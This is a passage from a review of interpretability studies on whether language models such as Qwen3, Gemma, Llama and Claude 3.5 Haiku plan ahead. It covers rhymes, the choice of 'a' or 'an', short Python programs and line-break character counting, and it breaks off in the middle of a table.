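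### "In the night" and other short phrases

A few graphs for Qwen3 14B looked more like Haiku's. In most couplets, the features leading to the rhyme represented a sound, but in some they represented a specific word that the model had not yet written. In one couplet ending with "in the night", a "say night" feature was active before the model reached "night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model might use such features to plan a short phrase, even if not a whole line.

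They tested this in ordinary prose, where the model has no rhyme to look back to. They strengthened these features while the model continued 100 short fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For one fragment, the model would normally have written "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "say night" feature strengthened, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a feature for "dream" often produced phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream".

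An output counted as planning only if it contained the target word, stayed coherent up to that word, and adapted the words before it to fit. A program checked for the word, and Claude judged coherence. The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand. They assessed adaptation themselves because Claude's answers on it were unreliable.

Larger models produced the target word more often and adapted the preceding words more often, but their outputs weren't more coherent. Even in Qwen3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs met all three requirements. The result also depended on steering strength. When the steering was too strong, the model inserted the word where it didn't fit or wrote only that word.

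This is a sign of backward planning, but over a very short distance. "In the night" is a common phrase, and the feature may just make familiar phrases ending in "night" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this too, though they say they are rather uncertain about it. The prose test also shows only what the features can do when strengthened. They appeared in a small minority of the couplets, so even if Qwen3 uses them to plan short phrases, they can't explain most of its rhymes.

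## Rhyming couplets steered and patched in 1B to 70B models

Hanna and Ameisen had to find transcoder features for each rhyme before they could steer Qwen3. Two other studies changed the residual stream directly, which requires no transcoders, so they could cover more models. One of them, *What's the plan?*, calls implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present from 1 billion parameters upward, while Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen3 models plan little when they complete couplets.

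### Steering towards a rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They appear to count the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model separately, so the 23 models cover about a dozen sizes.

They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they took the average activity at one token over the lines that end in each family and computed the difference:

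$$s_{A \to B} = m\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average residual stream at a given layer and token, and $m = 1.5$ makes the vector somewhat larger than the natural difference. Averaging over many lines should cancel most of their subject matter and leave the rhyme. The researchers added the vector at a single token of a new first line, either its last word or the newline, and let the model write the second line.

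For example, Gemma 2 9B continued "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In most of the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the worst at rhyming without steering. These rates may be slightly too high because the researchers used whichever layer and token worked best for each model and pair of rhyme families.

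The vector probably replaced a sound rather than a shared word ending, such as a final "-ight" token. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens, and the results barely changed when the researchers counted only first lines that end in a single-token word.

Jacopin reran the steering on three of the models and questioned the comparisons between them. Steering cut the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. The vectors' lengths ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier may steer some models much more strongly than others.

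This is a good reason not to rank models by how well steering works. It is a weaker objection to the basic result, because a longer vector doesn't steer more strongly if all of the model's activity is proportionally larger too. The rerun also used a fixed layer about 80% of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched all layers and found that steering the last word usually works best in early ones.

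### Finishing the second line without the first

A new rhyme doesn't show that the model prepared for it, so Maar and colleagues tested for preparation with a method they call regeneration. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. One line, from a couplet about a house of "reddish brick", became "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model chose these words to prepare for "trick", it should supply a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, even though "brick" is no longer in the prompt. The researchers used the average frequency of the other rhyme families as the chance level.

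All the models beat chance. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. This is the main evidence for planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters, because it suggests that steering changes the words leading up to the last one as well as the last word itself.

The ordinary lines are less convincing evidence than the steered ones. A first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about soaring and joy more likely whatever the rhyme, which makes "sing" a reasonable guess for the missing word. The chance level doesn't correct for this. Steering is a better control because it changes the rhyme but keeps the first line. The steering vector might still encode some meaning as well as sound, since lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" tend to have related subjects.

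Regeneration also doesn't show how early the preparation began. The words "bathed in a golden" lead to "light" regardless of how the line started, so a model that began preparing for the rhyme only four or five words before the end could still pass.

The paper also measures when steering takes effect, by comparing the model's predictions with and without steering at each token of the second line. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the most likely next word as early as the second word of the line, from "it" to "all". The predictions as a whole stayed similar at that point and diverged more clearly at a later comma. So steering can affect a line almost from the start, but a different early word doesn't necessarily help the line reach its rhyme.

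### The newline in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B

Steering the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Steering the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku held its candidate words, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In those two models, it worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, though slightly less well than steering the last word.

Maar and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B without steering it. They blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. With both blocked, the model rhymed poorly. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well, although regeneration scores were highest with neither blocked. When only the last word was blocked, the newline must still have been able to attend to it, or the model would have had no access to the rhyme. The newline therefore seems to hold a copy of the rhyme that the model can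 use in normal operation.

A feature in Gemma 2 9B makes it less likely that this copy is just left over from the previous word. The researchers found an SAE feature that responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, it was also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second. Both newlines follow an "-ight" word, but the model still has a rhyme to write only after the first. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no such response at the newline, which fits with newline steering failing in that model.

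To find out how the rhyme gets from the newline into the second line, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on four couplets and looked at points where steering changed the next few words. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attended only to the last word and newline of the first line. They did this throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only towards the end of that line.

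The researchers then copied the output of just these two heads from the steered run into an unsteered run:

| Without steering | With steering | Share of the effect from two heads |
|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| the day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% |

The percentages measure the model's preference between the first tokens of the two phrases. In the first couplet, steering moved the logit difference from −2.6 to 5.48. The two heads moved it to 4.61, which is 89% of the change from steering. In the last couplet, they moved it only to −1.07, so the model still slightly preferred its original phrase.

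The evidence comes from only four couplets, and the researchers chose points where steering had a large effect. Still, the mechanism resembles the one that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3, where attention heads also wait until near the end of the second line to retrieve the rhyme from the first.

### Probes and patches in models up to 70B

Ma and Rui asked separately whether the newline contains the rhyme and whether the model uses that information. They studied 14 models: Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B, Gemma 3 from 1B to 27B, and Llama 3 from 1B to 70B.

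For the first question, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, so as a control they used a probe to predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. The control did no better than guessing from word frequencies, and the probes at the newline did far better than the control.

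They then compared probes at the newline with probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the newline probes' accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. The probe results alone would suggest that large models in general plan at the newline.

Patching gave a different picture. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word, such as "doom" and "dread", and copied activity from one prompt into the other. After a successful patch, a couplet that should have rhymed with "doom" continued "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". They sampled 20 continuations per pair. The table gives results for some of the models when they patched one token in every layer at once:

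| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The 7% for the smallest Qwen3 model is probably due to chance, since replacing the rhyme word itself had even less effect. Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the newline.

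Patching the rhyme word at a single layer was very effective in the early layers of Gemma 3 27B. Around layer 30, this effect dropped sharply and the effect of patching the newline rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the rhyme word worked at every layer, while patching the newline never did.

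Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using far more couplets. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other two models. These results agree with Maar and colleagues' findings for all three model families. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so their results don't conflict with those for Gemma 2 9B.

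The activations at the newline may encode the sound of the word before it, and a probe would detect that sound even if no later computation uses it.

### Five heads that copy the rhyme to the newline

In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced how information about the rhyme reaches the newline. Patching single attention heads had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the newline to the rhyme word. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

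This test could also include other information the heads had picked up. In a stricter version, Ma and Rui changed only the rhyme word, recorded the five heads' output at the newline, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the newline in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did MLP layers.

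The jump between three heads and five suggests that the heads are redundant, so the old rhyme can persist when only a few are changed. Adding heads beyond the fifth didn't help, and with 15 the rate fell to 32%. With only five pairs of prompts, exactly how much of the rhyme these heads carry is quite uncertain.

These five heads write the rhyme to the newline, while the two heads in Gemma 2 9B read it from the newline and the rhyme word as the model generates the second line.

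### Why "universal" and "little planning" are compatible

Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both changed the representation of a rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and both often got the new rhyme. They differ mainly in how they tested the words in between:

| | Regeneration test (Maar and colleagues) | Missing-word test (Hanna and Ameisen) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | the second line only | both lines |
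| Steering while it supplies the word | off | on, then off |
| Comparison | the line's own rhyme against other rhymes | the steered line against the original line |
| Result | above chance in all 23 models | the new rhyme is about equally likely after either line |

The regeneration test removes every other clue to the rhyme, so it can detect even a faint hint in the wording. In the missing-word test, the model can still get the rhyme from the first line.

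Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wording of a line raises the chance of an "-ight" ending from 5% to 15% when the model can't see the first line. The model would clearly pass the regeneration test. With the first line restored, the model can read the "-ight" sound there, which might raise the chance to about 60% after almost any wording. The effect of the wording would then barely show, as in the missing-word test. The same model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

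So the two results are best read as answers to different questions. Even in small models, the wording of a line prepares somewhat for its rhyme. But the models Hanna and Ameisen tested hardly depend on that preparation, because they can look up the rhyme sound.

So far, the evidence that open models plan a rhyme sound is much stronger than the evidence that they plan a particular rhyming word. Haiku's newline features represented particular words. Maar and colleagues looked for something similar by steering the newline towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families. They built these vectors from only a handful of prompts, so better vectors might have a larger effect.

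Both papers report that planning increases with model size, but better rhyming could account for part of this. All of Maar and colleagues' rhyme measures rise with the ability to rhyme. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that larger models use more distinct rhyming words, with a correlation of about 0.77, but that the trend is uneven within families. Rhyming words made up 16.3% of the vocabulary in Qwen3 14B's poems and only 14.5% in Qwen3 32B's. Gemma 3 4B also scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 12B. To isolate planning, researchers would need to compare models on couplets they rhyme equally reliably. When Maar and colleagues kept only reliable rhymes, their measures of how early steering takes effect became largely independent of their other measures.

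### Whether looking back at the rhyme is planning

Most of these models seem to store the rhyme information at the end of the first line and retrieve it late in the second. A sceptic can say that this isn't planning. As with the Qwen3 steering result, a model that writes most of the second line without first selecting an ending, then attends back to "wing", would pass the last-word steering test. If it attends back a few words before the end, it can also write "bathed in a golden" before "light" and pass the regeneration test.

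Ma and Rui's patching results support the sceptical view for most models. Patching the first few tokens of the second line never produced the new rhyme, so the start of the line doesn't seem to carry a rhyme the model has already chosen. Nainani and colleagues set a demanding standard, since their informal definition of planning requires the early representation to influence every word leading up to the planned one.

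Sceptics can also point to research on ordinary text. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts two explanations for why a model's activity might contain information about later words. The first is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something useless for the next token because it will help later. The second is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. The paper found mostly breadcrumbs in models the size of GPT-2, although pre-caching mattered more in larger ones.

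*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested Gemma 2 by predicting words up to five tokens further ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that help predict the next token. Much of what looks like foresight may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next token.

The best reply is that a model can plan a rhyme without choosing the word early and carrying it through the line. A poet can know that a line must end in "-ight" before choosing "light", and can glance at the previous line instead of memorising it. A transformer can likewise attend to any earlier token, so it may gain little by copying the sound forward. It is still planning if the required sound shapes the words before the rhyme, and steering results suggest that it does, at least for the last few words.

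The breadcrumbs explanation also fits couplets less well than ordinary text. The sound of "wing" presumably does little to help predict the first word of the next line, yet Gemma 3 27B has heads that copy it to the newline, and later layers use the copy. In Gemma 2 9B, the "-ight" feature is active at the newline when a rhyme is still to come and inactive when the couplet is complete, which looks more like preparation than a by-product.

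These two models seem to plan a rhyme sound. The others are more exactly described as doing a "late lookup" followed by a few words of preparation. Jacopin suggests three possible reasons why the newline has no effect on the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B: the model is too small, its plan takes a form that transcoders miss, or it improvises. The earlier newline patching in that model makes the second reason unlikely. Newline steering works in Gemma 2 9B, which fits the first reason, but size can't be the full explanation because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the newline either.

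Part of this dispute is about terminology, but an experiment could settle the rest. Researchers could let a model attend to the first line until a few words before the end of the second, then block that attention. The model would still produce the rhyme if it had already selected one, but not if it relies on looking back at the first line near the end. The published experiments blocked or redirected attention throughout the second line, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

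## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun is written

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue "an accountant". The noun isn't in the prompt, but "an" is right only because of it, so a model that reliably chooses "an" must already favour the noun. When writing a couplet, by contrast, a model can look back at the first line for the rhyme. Choosing the article is still much easier than leading up to a rhyme, because the noun is just one word further on and only the article has to suit it. If small models plan at all, they should therefore do so on this task.

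Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models three choices of this kind:

| Choice | Example | Prompts | Results on the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | 458 | "an": above 0.8 only at 14B |
| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | 360 | "is": perfect from 8B |
| el / la (Spanish "the") | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el pulpo" (the octopus) | 411 | "la": never above 0.6 |

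The scores are recall, which for "an" means the share of prompts needing "an" on which the model chose it.

### From "financial records" to "an" in Qwen3 14B

Before each a/an prompt, the researchers put one completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist". Without it, the models often didn't write an article.

In the graph for the accountant prompt, the description of the job activates features for "accountant" at the last word, "is". These features activate others that promote the word "accountant", including one for its opening letters, "acc". The word-promoting features then activate "say an" features, which raise the logit for "an". The "accountant" features respond to the concept in any text, as the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to.

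Only a small part of the total influence on the output passes through the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest comes from features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. The planning features then only have to favour one over the other. Their share of the influence is larger when the model correctly writes "an" than when it should write "an" but doesn't. For "a", the difference is smaller and reversed. The model seems to write "a" by default and to need the noun mainly when "an" is correct.

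### How the choice improves with size

Of the 458 prompts, 353 need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two articles therefore need separate scores. All the models had recall above 0.8 on "a". On "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models scored zero because they always chose "a". The 4B model did better, the 8B model better still, and only the 14B model exceeded 0.8.

When the researchers supplied the right article, the small models generally completed it with the intended noun more than 60% of the time. This slightly overstates how well the models could predict the noun without help, because "an" itself rules out most nouns.

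The dogs prompts give cleaner evidence. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number nearly every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. The 14B model and the larger Qwen3 32B did worse on this test. They tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", apparently because grammar influenced their answers more than arithmetic did.

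The size at which the models succeed depends on which word they have to choose. Qwen3 8B was perfect on "is" but not yet reliable on "an", while the 4B model scored just below chance on "is". So there doesn't seem to be one size at which Qwen3 acquires a general ability to plan.

### Changing the "accountant" features

To test the graphs, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule that picks out the planning features for every prompt. A feature qualifies if it is active on the last word of the prompt and either promotes the planned noun (or its opening letters) or has that noun in five of the ten texts that activate it most. They then changed these features in two ways:

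- On prompts that a model had answered correctly, they set the planning features to zero. This made "an" less likely where it was the right answer.
- On prompts that a model had got wrong, they set the features to five times their usual values. This made "an" much more likely where it was the right answer, with slightly larger gains in larger models.

Neither change had much effect on prompts that need "a", as one would expect if "a" is the default.

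As a baseline, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active on the last word. Zeroing these features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help. The improvement from strengthening the planning features therefore depends on which features are strengthened.

The same result could arise if the direction of an "accountant" feature happened to overlap with the direction that the model decodes as "an". The feature would then raise the logit for "an" directly, with no intermediate step to determine which article the noun needs. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the useful effect must therefore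 pass through other features, presumably the "say an" ones.

A steering test in simple children's stories supports this. Strengthening the noun features often made the models write the noun, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. If the noun features promoted the article directly, the article should have appeared more often.

One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word made of several tokens, so writing "an" is no more of a plan than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar results. Features for "1" activated features that promote "is", and changing the number features changed how likely the model was to choose "is". "Is" and "1" do not form a stock phrase as an article and its noun might, so the reply seems right for the verb, but it doesn't resolve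 the objection for the article.

Even so, the causal tests cover whole datasets instead of a few chosen prompts, so the evidence reaches level 4. It is the best evidence for backward planning in any Qwen3 model, though only over a distance of one word.

### The "nascent" mechanism in the 4B and 8B models

The interventions also worked in Qwen3 4B and 8B, which often fail on "an" when left alone. These models evidently have a usable route from the noun to the article. Hanna and Ameisen call their mechanism nascent, and they counted planning features to find out what it lacks:

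| Model | Planning features when "an" is chosen correctly | Planning features when the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | (never correct) | very few |
| 4B and 8B | many | far fewer |
| 14B | many | slightly fewer |

The middle-sized models seem to fail mostly because the noun isn't active enough when they choose the article. Weak connections from the noun to the "say an" features could also contribute, but the researchers didn't measure those.

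The count may also reflect how clearly each description suggests its noun. If the 4B model has few "accountant" features active on a prompt, it may be unsure of the noun, in which case its failure has as much to do with recall as with planning. Comparing only prompts on which a model is equally confident of the noun would separate recall from planning.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

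The Spanish results are much weaker. Recall of "la" improved with model size but stayed at or below 0.6, and no model was perfect even on "el", the more common form. The graphs contained few planning features, and zeroing or strengthening them had little effect.

The planning features that did appear responded to the English noun. This could be part of the problem, because "octopus" has no grammatical gender, so the model can't choose between "el" and "la" until it has reached "pulpo". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the failure to Qwen3's limited ability in languages other than English and Chinese.

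They therefore tried Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, a bit like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun that follows, so the model again has to plan ahead. Using ten prompts, they suppressed one prompt's planning features and activated another's. The model then produced the other prompt's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often.

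Freezing the other features cut the effect by about half. If there were no intermediate step between the noun and the measure word, freezing them should have made no difference. Many of the graphs had no feature for the particular measure word, but the model probably has the intermediate step and the transcoders missed it. Ten prompts are too few to show much about how often Qwen3 plans in Chinese.

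### Steering the answer to a question in 23 models

*What's the plan?* reports planning of this kind in far smaller models. Besides couplets, it tests questions whose answers are nouns, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each of 20 nouns, Maar and colleagues built steering vectors from 13 questions that strongly suggest the noun, using the same averaging method as for rhymes. They then added the vector for one noun at the end of a question about another, before the model began its answer.

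Steering made the new noun more common in the answers. It worked fairly well on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as one about an endangered large mammal ("elephant" or "whale"). On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the new noun still appeared far less often than it did in answers to questions meant to elicit it. The researchers think the plan for an answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so changing one place replaces only part of it.

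Steering the models from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" also made them use "an" less and "a" more, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. This happened in all 23 models, including the ones with only 1 billion parameters.

This appears to contradict the Qwen3 results, in which the smallest models never chose "an". But the two tests differ in several ways that all favour a positive result in Maar and colleagues' experiment:

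- **The standard is lower.** Hanna and Ameisen count a success only if "an" is the model's prediction. The other test requires only that the share of answers with "an" move in the expected direction. A model that picks "an" on a fifth of the prompts that need it would do badly on the first measure and could still pass the second.
- **The prompt contains both articles.** Every question follows two worked examples, whose answers are "a bicycle" and "an airplane". The single example in the Qwen3 prompts came at random from a set in which 77% of the nouns take "a".
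- **The questions are easy.** The researchers kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer.
- **Steering adds a push.** They used the layer and position where it worked best. Multiplying planning features by five also raised "an" in Qwen3 models that usually fail without help.

So in a small model, the upcoming noun may influence the article only weakly, and rarely enough to overcome the model's bias toward "a". Both papers could be right about the models they have in common.

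The steering result also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that steering changes the article directly rather than through the noun. All the questions used to build the "eye" vector lead to "an", and all those used for the "heart" vector lead to "a", so the difference between the vectors could include information about the article as well as the noun. A first check would be to build vectors from pairs of nouns that take the same article and test whether steering with them leaves the article unchanged. The frozen-feature test in Qwen3 addresses a similar worry, but nobody has run it on the other model families.

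Maar and colleagues tried to distinguish the two possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, using the choice between "is" and "are". One question described seven keys, of which four were lost. Steering towards an answer of one made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers instead put "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number as well as the verb.

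That example is unusually strong, though. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. With ten such questions, the keys question alone would account for nearly all of that 9.4%. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. This looks more like a change to the verb alone.

### Planning in short programs by Gemma 2 2B

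Programmers often have to write something that makes sense only because of what comes later, so code is another natural place to look for short-range planning. Nainani and colleagues, who found only improvisation in Gemma 2 2B's carrot couplet, applied the same two tests to short Python programs, using 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model solves correctly.

One task was to sort a list of school subjects by their marks. Each entry has the subject first and the mark second, and Python counts positions from 0, so the mark is at position 1. The model wrote:

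`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The part after the comma makes Python sort by position 1. Without it, the program would be valid but would sort by the subject's name. The comma is a little like "an", because it is needed only because of what the model will write next.

Nainani and colleagues found features at the word "sorted" that promote "1", a digit that appears nowhere in the task. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function there, without the later "1". The program then failed its tests.

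This meets their standard for planning, but the features begin in the model's first layer, after very little computation. They may represent something vaguer, such as the need for a further instruction about how to sort.

Another of their examples is harder to accept. For a task about tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), they trace the plan for a "2" in the final formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions are "find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model's computation at "find" can't use the words that come after it, so it could not yet have determined which formula it would need. Suppressing the feature did change the program, so it matters in some way, but it can't be a plan for that formula. The search for the earliest moment of planning evidently goes back too far in some cases.

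The method clearly labeled 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The researchers excluded cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppression made the model write nonsense. They found no rule for when the model plans, and the model could switch between planning and improvisation within one program.

They also gave the 24 tasks to the base version of the model, which hasn't had instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were spread randomly over the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planning tasks is about 1%. But the planning tasks may just be harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score isn't evidence against this, because the researchers chose tasks it could solve.

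The individual failures are more informative. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the right formula. On a task about arranging digits into the largest possible number, the instruction-tuned model prepared to sort the digits, while the base model prepared to write "max" and never sorted them. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose a better plan but doesn't create the ability to plan.

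The Qwen3 results partly agree. The base models from 1.7B up were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned ones, so they didn't need instruction tuning for that. But only the instruction-tuned models reached high recall on "is", although the base models could also do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reflects the training data, because sentences about accountants resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

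## Counting characters to place a line break

A line break, like the word "an", can depend on a word the model has not yet written. Many emails, source files and scanned court rulings have a fixed maximum line width, and a line ends when the next word would not fit. To place the break correctly, a model has to determine how many characters the line already holds, how many it can hold and how long the next word is. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to learn all of this indirectly.

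*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to place a line break. It came out seven months after the original Haiku papers and covers a single mechanism in much more detail.

### Room for "tin" but not for "aluminum"

One prompt that Gurnee and colleagues use has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so Haiku writes the word.

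The prompt doesn't include the limit. An earlier line has 49 characters and breaks before "the", which would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The researchers did not establish how well Haiku combines such clues from several lines. But when they wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku usually placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

### Ten features along one curve

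Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Haiku's early layers that each respond to a certain range of character counts. They used a crosscoder, which is related to the transcoder and has features that span several layers. At "called", two of these features are active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for roughly 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line.

The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of one continuous quantity. To check, the researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. In the space they span, the averages form a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. Each feature covers a stretch of the curve, and the two or three that are active at once locate a point on it.

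A curve in six dimensions keeps 150 counts distinguishable. A straight line would be simpler, but it would need much larger activity for high counts than for low ones, and giving every count its own direction would use up too much of the residual stream. The model can also rotate the curve, which is important in the next step.

Attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the last newline, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that number by about four characters per token and corrects for recent tokens that are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

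### Comparing the count with the width

The newline tokens hold a second curve, for the width of the line they ended. Further into the model, what the researchers call boundary heads compare the two curves. An attention head attends to an earlier token when a vector computed from the current token matches one computed from the earlier token. If $c_i$ is the point for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ is the point for a width of $k$, the strength of the match is

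$$\mathrm{score}(i,k) = (W_Q c_i)\cdot(W_K w_k)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights. In a boundary head, these weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that the score is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width.

A single boundary head isn't precise enough. One, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model usually has about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different rotation, and their combined output distinguishes cases that a single head's output does not.

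An ordinary attribution graph leaves out this comparison, so the researchers had to examine the heads' weights and the features that made them attend to the newline.

### Deciding whether the word fits

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining, $r$, and the length of the next token, $\ell$, vary along almost perpendicular directions. A word fits if

$$r - \ell \geq 0$$

When the directions are perpendicular, a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On the example line, $r$ is 50 − 42 = 8, so the result is −1 for "aluminum" and 4 for "tin". On real text, such a boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

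In the graph for the aluminum prompt, a late feature for words too long for the line raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line. Like the "accountant" features in Qwen3, "say aluminum" influences a token before its own word.

The causal evidence is good. Removing the six counting directions made Haiku much worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the representation of the count on the aluminum prompt with the average representation of a different count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

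The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried left the newline as the top prediction, and most of the pairs that seriously disrupted that prediction come from code.

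### Counting features in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the counting features in Gemma 3 4B in the same October 2026 study that examined addition. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to widths from 30 to 80 characters and recorded how often each transcoder feature was active at each character count. Layer 20 had eight features with a clean peak. Seven of them each tracked a single neuron that peaked at about the same count, though some matches were loose, with correlations ranging from 0.44 to 0.98.

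This reproduces the first part of Haiku's mechanism at level 2, but not the comparison with the line width or the final decision. The paper also has some puzzling evidence on the geometry and causal role of the count. The averages form a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22, but the directions that hold the count have a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5. Gemma may do most of its useful counting early, in a less tidy form. If so, the clean features at layer 20 would matter less than they seem to.

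The seven-out-of-eight figure also comes from the cleanest features in one layer. Across all 34 layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 of these closely matched a neuron's weights.

### How many transcoder features match single neurons

The same pattern appears well beyond line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how common neuron features are in 13 open transcoders, counting a feature only if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These are some of the results for the second half of each model's layers:

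| Model | Share of all features | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 35% |
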